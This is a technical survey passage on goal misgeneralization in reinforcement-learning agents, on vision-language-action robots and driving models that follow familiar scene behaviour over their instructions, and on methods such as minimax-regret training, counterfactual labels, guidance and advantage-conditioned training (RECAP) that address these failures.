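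In another maze, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but only opening chests brings reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Collecting keys and opening chests did not coincide perfectly as goals even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because they come up more often than rewards do.

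### Color, shape and the random seed

The intended goal was clear to the designer in these games, but Langosco and colleagues also built a case in which it is unclear. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

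*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces such agents' apparent preference for color over shape to an arbitrary choice of which color channel they use to detect the goal. The agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. If it uses green, a red line is hard to see, and the agent goes to the yellow gem by default.

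To test this, they simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green, many chose the line, but others still chose the gem. With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channel explains much of the preference but not all of it. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so tests on a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

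Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities across many training histories. Their agents learned to reach one colored shape in a maze, and most then trained on a second. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects. For 108 agents, they gave every object a score and modeled the choice between A and B as

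P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ converts the difference into a probability. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences between objects that they had never seen together. Shape influenced those preferences more than color did, the reverse of the result with the gem.

Earlier goals also persisted. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features only until the goal's score is high enough. Suppose the required score is 4 and colors and shapes gain value equally fast.

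| Training | Blue | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After the first stage in the last row, a red cross already scores 2 for its shape, so red and cross need to gain only 1 point each. The agent ends up preferring a blue ring to a red one, even though its latest goal was red. The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, so their results describe tendencies across histories better than the effect of any particular history.

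### An agent that follows the wrong guide

Another agent's behavior can also convey the task. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know. In training, it can often follow a partner that knows the order. The agent gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and observes its past rewards.

At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it closely and did far worse than a random policy, although it could have used the negative rewards it observed as a signal to stop and explore. The partner's route works here much like a specification. In training, following the partner had never conflicted with visiting the spheres in the right order, so the agent did not need to learn which should take priority. The agent's developers suggest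 training with a wider range of partners.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Adding random coins or unreliable partners works if the designers know which coincidence to break. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find the revealing levels automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it falls short by:

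G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return under the true goal. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead seeks the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as large as possible.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this policy. If an adversary chose only the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the same policy would lose almost all of the available return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of the available levels.

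The guarantee assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, that revealing levels are available for training, and that the reward is correct in them. It also depends on using regret rather than low return. When the adversary looked for low returns instead, usually about 80% of the levels it stored for the corner maze were impossible to solve, and the agents learned little. An impossible level has no regret because no policy could do better.

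Their experiments used three grid mazes. In each, they varied the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Maze | Usual levels | Revealing levels | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

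The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. The threshold can also depend a lot on how the observation encodes each object. In the dish maze, the researchers encoded the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When they encoded both once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares.

One regret-based method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. A second, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of those levels. When 1% of levels in the corner maze were revealing, every regret-based version learned to go for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. ACCEL succeeded in all three mazes at every share of revealing levels down to 1 in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible return for each level. In the main experiments, ACCEL's alterations could not turn an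 ordinary level into a revealing one. When they could, ACCEL worked even with no revealing levels in the original mix.

Without that program, the method has to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent has obtained there. This failed badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An agent that wastes time on keys rarely achieves a high return in a level with few chests, so the method underestimates its regret there and selects other levels instead of the ones that could correct the agent.

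*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) confirms that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. It proposes a new estimate based on negative advantages, which occur when an action turns out worse than the policy's average. The new estimate outperformed the existing ones, and combining it with a generator that receives more frequent feedback on its levels helped most in large environments. A test on keys and chests would show whether the estimate can also detect an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal.

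## Robots given instructions that the scene does not suggest

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes had to learn their task from rewards, but many robots are given theirs in a sentence. In recent tests, robots often repeated what people had demonstrated in the same scene instead of following the instruction, which should make the user's goal clear even when the scene suggests a different one.

### From a sentence to a movement

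The robots in these tests run vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A VLA starts out as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to perform tasks such as describing a photograph. The VLA converts patches of each image and the words of the instruction into tokens, which a transformer processes together. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision Overrides Language* that an instruction takes up dozens of tokens and the images hundreds or thousands, which could leave the words with little influence. However, attention can give most of its weight to a few tokens, so the count alone is weak evidence of this.

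An action is a short list of numbers that specify how far the robot's hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should close. VLAs usually predict a chunk of several consecutive actions at once. They differ in how they produce the numbers. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the range of each number into bins and gave each bin its own token, so their model predicts a movement much as it would predict a word. The 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA-OFT outputs the numbers directly.

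Pi-0 and pi-0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into an action chunk. In training, a network v minimizes

‖v(aₜ, t, C) − (a₁ − a₀)‖², where aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁.

Here a₁ is a recorded chunk, a₀ is random noise, t lies between 0 and 1, and C is what the transformer computes from the images and the instruction. The network learns the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To act, the system draws new noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the policy doesn't have to average two good options.

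VLAs usually learn first from large collections of recordings and then from a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot and its tasks. In this second stage, called fine-tuning, people often record the same task repeatedly in one scene. Lian and colleagues note that if a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always to open it. The instruction is then redundant, as in the example with the two tables.

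### Taking the instruction away

Most researchers test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by very little. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time on average, which a policy could achieve by recognizing the scene and repeating a memorized movement.

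Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from the input of three fine-tuned models. Lian and colleagues trained a model that never received instructions. The table gives success rates without instructions on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Pi-0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| Pi-0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
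| Model trained without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

Across all four groups, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and pi-0.5 succeeded 51.7% of the time. The Goal group is the exception because its tasks share one scene, so the image does not reveal which task the user wants. A robot that always did the same one of the group's ten tasks would succeed 10% of the time.

When given an empty instruction, Pi-0 lost most of its success in every group. This does not show that it used the meaning of its instructions, because an empty instruction is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar input can disrupt even a policy that makes poor use of ordinary instructions.

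Zhou and colleagues found similar behavior when they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters. The robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, as it had in training. When they took the dressing away, it grasped at the empty spot, and when they put a can of soup there, it grasped the soup. These are individual demonstrations without success rates. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites LIBERO-Plus, another extension of the benchmark, as further evidence that VLAs often behave much the same when the instruction is changed or removed.

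A policy that ignores its instructions will do equally well however they are worded, so robustness to paraphrases doesn't show understanding. Scenes with several possible tasks provide a better test. Park and colleagues cite a study, LIBERO-Para, in which paraphrases substantially lowered success on the Goal tasks, which use such scenes. Models may therefore use the words when the scene doesn't determine the task, but partly as familiar labels for particular movements.

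Other failures in LIBERO-PRO have little to do with language, since a robot could understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out because an object had moved. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object more than 0.2 units from its usual place, success fell to zero for pi-0 and an earlier OpenVLA model, and the robot's hand still reached for the old location. Pi-0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units. On Goal tasks with changed positions, pi-0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models never did.

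### Asking for another task in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether robots follow counterfactual instructions. It keeps LIBERO's scenes, but in each one the robot is told to do a feasible task other than the one it was trained on there, such as moving an object that had only been part of the background. Some of its 50 tasks involve objects that were absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They also measured how often it touched the object from the training task, or completed that task instead.

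| Model | Touched requested object | Touched trained object | Completed requested task | Completed trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| Pi-0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| Pi-0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Pi-0.5 was more than four times as likely to complete the trained task as the requested one. Another reason for its low success rate is that it completed the requested task in fewer than half of the runs in which it touched the right object.

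The instruction did have some effect. Fang and colleagues plotted where pi-0.5 grasped and found that its grasps clustered around the trained object when it received the training instruction or no instruction. With a counterfactual instruction, its grasps were spread over both the trained object and the requested one.

The familiar object seems to attract the robot. When the researchers removed it from 15 of the scenes and kept the counterfactual instructions, average success for OpenVLA-OFT, pi-0 and pi-0.5 rose from 20% to 40%. So the robots could do more of the requested tasks than their earlier results suggested. But part of the gain might not come from following the instructions, because a robot that reaches for any object it sees has fewer wrong ones to choose from.

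A physical robot behaved the same way. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot took the middle cup 8 times out of 10 when asked for the left one, and 7 times when asked for the right one. In another scene, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. It often added the banana when asked only for the apple, and often kept the original order when asked to reverse it.

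### Opposite instructions for the same drive

A policy can succeed on one instruction by coincidence, because it might have done the same thing without the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests driving models on pairs of runs. Both runs start a simulated car from the same situation, with the same random seed, but the car gets conflicting instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight". Each run has to fulfill its own instruction, not the other one, and meet safety and timing requirements. A car that always turned left would complete one of these two instructions but fail the pair.

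The main test has 64 pairs of instructions, with each pair worded in three ways. Of the six main systems, LMDrive completed the most instructions (12.2%) but never completed both instructions in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed about 8% of instructions and 1% of pairs. The other three completed less than 2% of instructions and no pairs. Across all six systems, 93.2% of successful runs were paired with a failed run.

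Low competence explains most of this figure, which You et al. interpret as a sign that language does not reliably control the system. If a system understood every instruction but carried out only 8% of them, at random, about 92% of its successes would also lack a counterpart. You et al. calculate that a system that ignored the words and chose between two maneuvers at random could complete up to a quarter of the pairs.

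The paths that models predict before any driving are better evidence, because they don't depend on how well the car can follow them. For 441 pairs of instructions in recorded road scenes, You and colleagues compared the paths that four systems planned under each instruction. Reference paths for the two instructions were almost 4 meters apart on average, but the systems' paths differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 meters.

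Good driving scores can hide a failure to follow instructions. In 30 pairs of runs set in reconstructions of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along its route, yet it completed none of the pairs. SimLingo was the only system to complete a pair in these scenes, and it completed just one, keeping to 3–7 km/h in one run and 8–12 km/h in the other. In one CARLA test, Alpamayo 1.5 was instructed to stay behind a slow truck but overtook it.

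The instructions in a few other tests were unsafe or impossible to follow. The six systems correctly refused three times, but they failed all 24 attempts that called for a safe alternative. A car can avoid a dangerous action by standing still, which is easier than finding a useful alternative.

### Instructions about how to act

Park and colleagues tested whether VLAs can use instructions that describe how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by the green end," rather than just name it, such as "put the carrot on the plate." They ran five models on simulated tasks in SIMPLER, such as putting a spoon on a towel, and collected the failed attempts. A vision-language model then generated a correction from the video of each failure, such as moving the gripper further to the right before closing it. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections identified the actual cause of the failure.

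The researchers then repeated each failed attempt from the same starting position. Over the five models' 684 failures, the repeated attempts succeeded at these rates:

| Change from the failed attempt | Success |
|---|---|
| New random seed, same instruction | 20.9% |
| Same seed, neutral sentence added | 19.7% |
| Same seed, correction added | 10.2% |
| Same seed, opposite of the correction added | 8.2% |

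A correct hint was thus about half as useful as trying again. The neutral sentence, which asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, worked about as well as a new seed, so the longer input doesn't explain why corrections did badly. Corrections did no better with a new seed, succeeding 10.8% of the time, and the opposite corrections then succeeded 10.5% of the time.

Advice during an attempt did not help either. A second model monitored the robot and could add to its instruction every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, average success changed by −4 to +2 percentage points, depending on the VLA. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success fell by 12 to 17 points. Some of this advice may have been wrong, but the robots did little better with the corrections that had mostly passed a manual check.

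Park and colleagues suspect that the training data are responsible. A typical recording has one instruction for the whole episode, so the model never learns what should change when the words become more specific. To test this, they took existing notes on each stage of the recordings in BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and used a language model to turn them into about 270,000 sentences describing the robot's movement in each segment. They trained the five kinds of VLA with these sentences, and trained controls on the same recordings with only the original instructions.

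They then compared the robot's path after a correction with its path after the opposite correction. For example, they checked whether the hand was further to the right after a correction that mentioned the right than after one that mentioned the left. A policy that ignored the words would pass about half the time.

| | Original models | Controls | Trained on segment-level sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
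| Paths that followed the stated direction | 53.5% | 52.7% | 84.4% |
| Median shift in that direction | 0.21 cm | 0.15 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Failures recovered by a new seed | 20.9% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered by a correction | 10.2% | 5.9% | 12.1% |

The new sentences clearly made the robots more responsive, although the recorded movements were the same. But a correction still rescued slightly fewer attempts than a new seed. A hand that moves in the right direction can still fail by going too far or closing too early, and many failures in these tasks are due to chance, so a second attempt can succeed.

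Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, in which the robot cannot tell from the images alone what to do. In one task it must grasp a particular end of a carrot, and in another it must put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. Among otherwise successful attempts, the models trained on the new sentences followed the instruction 35% of the time for the carrot and 44% for the towel, compared with 55% and 53% for the original models. A policy that ignored the instruction would score about 50%.

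In a third task, the robot has to approach the carrot from one side to avoid a barrier that its camera cannot see. No successful attempt by any model avoided the barrier. Part of the barrier stands between the carrot and the plate, so the usual direct route always crosses it, and a policy that ignored the warning about the barrier would also score 0%.

The new sentences mostly described movements such as left, right, up and down, and rarely mentioned a side to approach from or a part of an object. The robots therefore learned to respond to the kinds of detail in their training sentences, but not to other kinds.

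### Adding instructions that nobody carried out

One remedy is to give the training data several instructions for the same image. Recording them all would be expensive, so Glossop and colleagues generate the missing ones from existing recordings. Their method, CAST, works as follows:

1. Divide each recording at points where the robot's behavior changes, such as the start of a turn.
2. Show the image from that point to a vision-language model and ask what else the robot could have done. If the robot turned right toward a hallway, the answer might be to go to the door, along with the simple command "turn left".
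3. Use a separate policy that has learned only such simple commands to generate the next few actions.
4. Add the new instruction and actions to the training data as an alternative ending.

The separate policy is less likely to ignore its input, because a command like "turn left" says something about the movement in almost any scene. Let c be the simple command that matches an action. Since the action determines c, the information that an instruction ℓ provides about the action a, given the observation o, has a lower limit:

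I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

The limit is high when the instructions for an image require several commands but each instruction matches only one. At a junction where "left" and "right" are equally common, the limit is 1 bit.

Glossop and colleagues tested a wheeled robot on 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park. They report a 27% improvement over the same model trained without counterfactual labels, presumably in percentage points, since they also report that success roughly doubled. For a robot arm, counterfactual labels doubled success in scenes with other objects it could have picked up. The model without these labels often wavered between two plausible actions, such as using the pot or the cloth. In scenes without distractors, the two models did about equally well, as expected from the redundancy argument.

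The gain came even though human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels as correct, and some of the generated movements would have led to a collision. The method also creates no new images, so the robot never practices from the places where an alternative ending would take it. When people walked in front of the wheeled robot, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40%, often because it did not return to its task after avoiding them.

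### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce, the method from Lian and colleagues, keeps the original data and changes the training objective. It adds 64 trainable tokens to the input, and the part of the model that generates movements receives only the vectors at these action tokens. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order determines what information reaches the movement:

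| Order of the input | What the action tokens can use |
|---|---|
| Images, instruction, action tokens | Images and instruction |
| Images, action tokens, instruction | Images only |

The model learns to predict the recorded action with both orders, and the robot later uses only the one that includes the instruction. A further term in the objective rewards a high value of

log p(ℓ | v, H) − log p(ℓ | v),

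where v stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction and H for the vectors at the action tokens. If H represents an action, this difference is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess. Reaching for the cup, for example, suggests that someone asked for the cup. Training does not adjust the second term, so the model can't increase the difference by becoming worse at predicting instructions from images.

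The implementation does not fully match this idea. Lian and colleagues take H from the ordering that puts the action tokens before the instruction, so H depends only on the images and cannot contain any information about the instruction that the images lack. The extra term may therefore help for another reason, such as giving the model practice at predicting text. This would fit the finding that, after robot training, the standard model responded to ordinary text questions with gibberish, while LangForce could still answer them.

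Whatever the mechanism, success on four SIMPLER tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the action tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. On 24 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A physical robot trained to move green, blue and yellow blocks also succeeded with an unseen red block in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 of 30 for the standard model. In the block demonstrations, however, several colors were always in view, so the instruction was never redundant. The experiments also measured success rather than responses to counterfactual instructions.

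Park and colleagues included LangForce in their tests of instructions about how to perform a task. With LangForce, the robot moved in the direction a correction specified in 48% of cases, no better than chance. Lian and colleagues had designed LangForce to identify the right task, and that ability did not carry over to these instructions.

### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues leave the trained VLA as it is and modify its output. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

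P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) × P(ℓ | a, o).

The first factor is how likely an action is in the scene, whatever the instruction. The second is how well the instruction fits the action. If the first is too strong, the robot repeats its usual behavior. Counterfactual action guidance therefore makes two predictions, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

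With ω = 0, the robot ignores the instruction, and with ω = 1, it acts as the original VLA would. Suppose the hand can move only sideways, with a can from the training task 10 cm to the left (−10) and the requested cup 10 cm to the right (+10). The model predicts −9 without the instruction and −1 with it, so the instruction shifts the prediction toward the cup, but not far enough to reach it.

| ω | Movement | Result |
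|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 + 1 × 8 = −1 | Still slightly toward the can |
| 1.5 | −9 + 1.5 × 8 = +3 | Toward the cup |
| 2 | −9 + 2 × 8 = +7 | Close to the cup |
| 3 | −9 + 3 × 8 = +15 | Past the cup |

If the model predicted −9 both with and without the instruction, no value of ω would change the result, because the method can only amplify an effect the instruction already has. It can also make a correct policy overshoot. If the model correctly predicted +10 with the instruction and −10 without it, ω = 1.5 would move the hand to +20. Fang and colleagues likewise found that high values of ω made the robot less accurate. They used 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the images.

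The prediction without the instruction can come from the same VLA with its text removed, or from a second model trained only on images. On LIBERO-CF, pi-0.5 had these results:

| | Completed requested task | Completed trained task |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance from the same model | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance from a second model | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance prevented the wrong task more effectively than it produced the right one. With a second model, the frequency of the trained task fell by 24.7 percentage points, but that of the requested task rose by only 8.5, so more runs completed neither task. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the requested tasks rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

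On the physical robot, guidance raised average success by 17.2 points. It helped little with the three cups, where the robot still took the middle one in 7 of 10 attempts when asked for the left. Computing two predictions for each action chunk raised the time per chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and a second model nearly doubles the memory required.

Image generators often use a similar kind of guidance that needs no second model, because the text is left out of some of the training examples. When Fang and colleagues trained pi-0.5 this way and then applied guidance, its success rate on the counterfactual spatial tasks was 3.7%, compared with 24.4% for the original model without guidance. Training on examples without instructions had apparently made the model rely even more on the images.

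### Small fine-tuning sets or VLAs in general

Many of these failures come from models fine-tuned on narrow data, and a few more demonstrations can make a large difference. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and up to two of each alternative task. They then instructed the robot to do four of the alternatives, ten times each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
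|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

As in CoinRun, a small share of examples that broke the coincidence helped a great deal. These demonstrations taught the robot to attend to the words and also how to perform the alternatives.

Some ability to follow new instructions comes from earlier training and survives fine-tuning. In one scene, pi-0.5 was fine-tuned only to pick up a cup, but it picked up a Rubik's Cube in 5 of 10 attempts and a small basketball in 6 of 10. In four of the five failures with the Rubik's Cube, the robot went for the cup instead, as it had been fine-tuned to do.

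Models also rely more on the instruction when they are trained on broader data. Lian and colleagues trained their standard model on two large and varied collections, and it succeeded in more than half of its attempts at the SIMPLER tasks. The version without instructions almost always failed, so the standard model cannot have learned to ignore its instructions.

The problem also occurs with large datasets. Glossop and colleagues trained their standard robot arm model on all 60,000 recordings in the Bridge collection, and it still did poorly when several objects were possible targets. The robots that made little use of corrections had also learned from large collections. These datasets lack several instructions for the same image, or several descriptions of the same task, and more recordings of the usual kind would not add them.

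None of these experiments gave a VLA the same counterfactual instructions before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the ability to follow instructions the models lost in fine-tuning and how much they never had. The experiments also did not include pi-0.7, a later model in the pi series.

Training on varied instructions may not be enough either. SimLingo's training data included alternative instructions and actions for the same driving scene, to stop it from relying on the scene alone. In Language2Drive's main test, it still completed both instructions in a pair in only 2 of 192 attempts. Many of those tasks were hard in other ways, such as parking in a numbered space on an unfamiliar map, so the result reflects its driving as well as its use of language.

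## Robots conditioned on the quality of their own actions

An instruction specifies what a robot should do but not how well. Recordings of one task can include quick attempts, slow ones, dropped objects and outright failures, and a policy that imitates them all learns a mixture of these behaviors. If the policy also receives a quality label as input, it can learn from every recording and then act as in the good ones. Physical Intelligence applied this to real robots in November 2025 with pi*-0.6, a VLA from the same series as pi-0.5. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, RECAP, which uses advantages instead of returns, like the better variant of Kumar and colleagues' reward-conditioned policies.

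### From a finished episode to a label

RECAP works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks the episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes, a human operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Every step costs 1 point, and a failed episode ends with a large extra penalty. In a successful episode, the return from any step onward is therefore minus the number of steps that remained.
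3. A value network learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. Returns are scaled to lie between −1 and 0 and divided into 201 bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The value V is the average over the bins, weighted by these probabilities.
4. The advantage of an action at step t compares the values before and after the next 50 steps, which take about a second:

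   A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(t + 50) − V(t).

5. If A is above a threshold, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The operator's corrections always count as positive.
6. The VLA learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input. Training omits the label from 30% of examples.
7. When the robot is put to work, it always receives "Advantage: positive".

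Suppose the value network predicts, before scaling, that a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 900 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the network then predicts 1,010 more, the advantage is −60.

The value network learns from how each episode ended, not by temporal differences. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the best possible estimator but found it simple and reliable. They first applied the method to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, setting the threshold so that about 30% of the data were positive. For the robot's own attempts, the share was usually about 40%, but only 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. After each round of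 attempts, they retrained from the original pre-trained model to keep errors from building up.

### Why asking for "positive" improves the policy

Let π_ref be the policy that produced the data, here a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot. Let G mean that an action has a positive label, and let o stand for the observation and instruction. The aim is a policy that favors actions likely to be positive but stays close to the data:

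π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × P(G | o, a)^β.

The exponent β sets how strongly the policy favors such actions. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | o, a) = π_ref(a | o, G) × P(G | o) / π_ref(a | o).

P(G | o) is the same for every action, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Substituting the rest gives

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × [π_ref(a | o, G) / π_ref(a | o)]^β.

With β = 1, this is π_ref(a | o, G), the distribution of recorded actions that had a positive label. Supervised learning with the label as an input estimates this distribution without calculating the probability of a particular action, which is difficult for flow-matching models.

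Suppose a robot can pick up a shirt by the collar or by the hem. In the data, it chose the collar 20% of the time, and 60% of those grasps were positive. It chose the hem 80% of the time, and 15% of those were positive. Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of choosing the collar by 0.6/0.15 = 4.

| β | Collar | Hem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the data) | 20% | 80% |
| 1 (label only) | 50% | 50% |
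| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

When β is above 1, the system amplifies the label's effect, just as counterfactual action guidance amplifies an instruction's effect. Amin and colleagues found that high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they mostly kept β at 1 and relied on the threshold instead.

In this example, β matters because the same grasp is sometimes labeled positive and sometimes negative. If the label depended only on an action's exact advantage, P(G | o, a) would always be 0 or 1, and every positive β would give the same policy. That policy would choose among the actions above the threshold in the same proportions as the data. If every state had at least one such action, the policy would also be at least as good as π_ref. The actions of π_ref have an average advantage of zero in every state by definition, and discarding the worst of them cannot lower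 that average.

### Requests beyond the data, and luck

RECAP allows only one request, "positive", which is common in the data by construction, so nobody has to search for a suitable target as they would with a decision transformer. However, the threshold for a positive label is set for a whole task, not for each state. If it is above zero, some states may have no recorded action far enough above average to be labeled positive. The policy is then not trained with the positive label in those states, even though the label is common elsewhere.

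The value estimate also reduces the credit given to lucky actions. If a robot leaves a box badly balanced on a stack and the box happens to stay up, the episode succeeds. But the value just after the placement reflects how often episodes with badly balanced boxes ended in failure, so the placement is likely to get a negative label. Luck within the 50 steps can still affect the label. During pre-training, the advantage uses the actual return to the end of the episode, so luck affects it more, but each example needs only one value estimate.

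A strict threshold can bring the problem back. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, the average return in the data is 0.5. If the bet pays out at once, the advantage is 0.4 for the safe action and 0.5 for a winning bet. With a threshold of 0, both count as positive, and the policy chooses the safe action 91% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.45 leaves only winning bets as positive, so the policy always gambles.

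Because the label has only two values, a user cannot request a particular level of performance. "Positive" covers everything above the threshold, and slightly slow movements get the same "negative" label as disastrous ones. Apart from changing β, the only way to set a different standard is to relabel the data and train again.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot. They measured success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The table compares the final models with the same VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations alone.

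| Task | Time limit | Effect of training on the robot's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Throughput up by 50%; success was already high |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Throughput doubled after two rounds, following a drop in the first |

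Final success rates were near or above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. In a longer run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

The T-shirt result is the cleanest test of learning from labels, because it used only the robot's own attempts, 300 in each of two rounds. The other tasks also used human corrections. The espresso data, for example, included 414 episodes without corrections and 429 with them, so part of the improvement may have come from imitating the operators.

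On the T-shirts and shorts task, advantage-weighted regression and PPO did much worse with the same data. Advantage-weighted regression, which has no label input, reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was slower. PPO was stable only with small updates. But both methods started from pi-0.6, an earlier model without the advantage-based pre-training, so the label input may not explain the whole difference.

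Another experiment targeted a single mistake, folding an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, the training involved no human interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones, so it is unclear whether the robot learned to avoid the mistake from its own experience alone.

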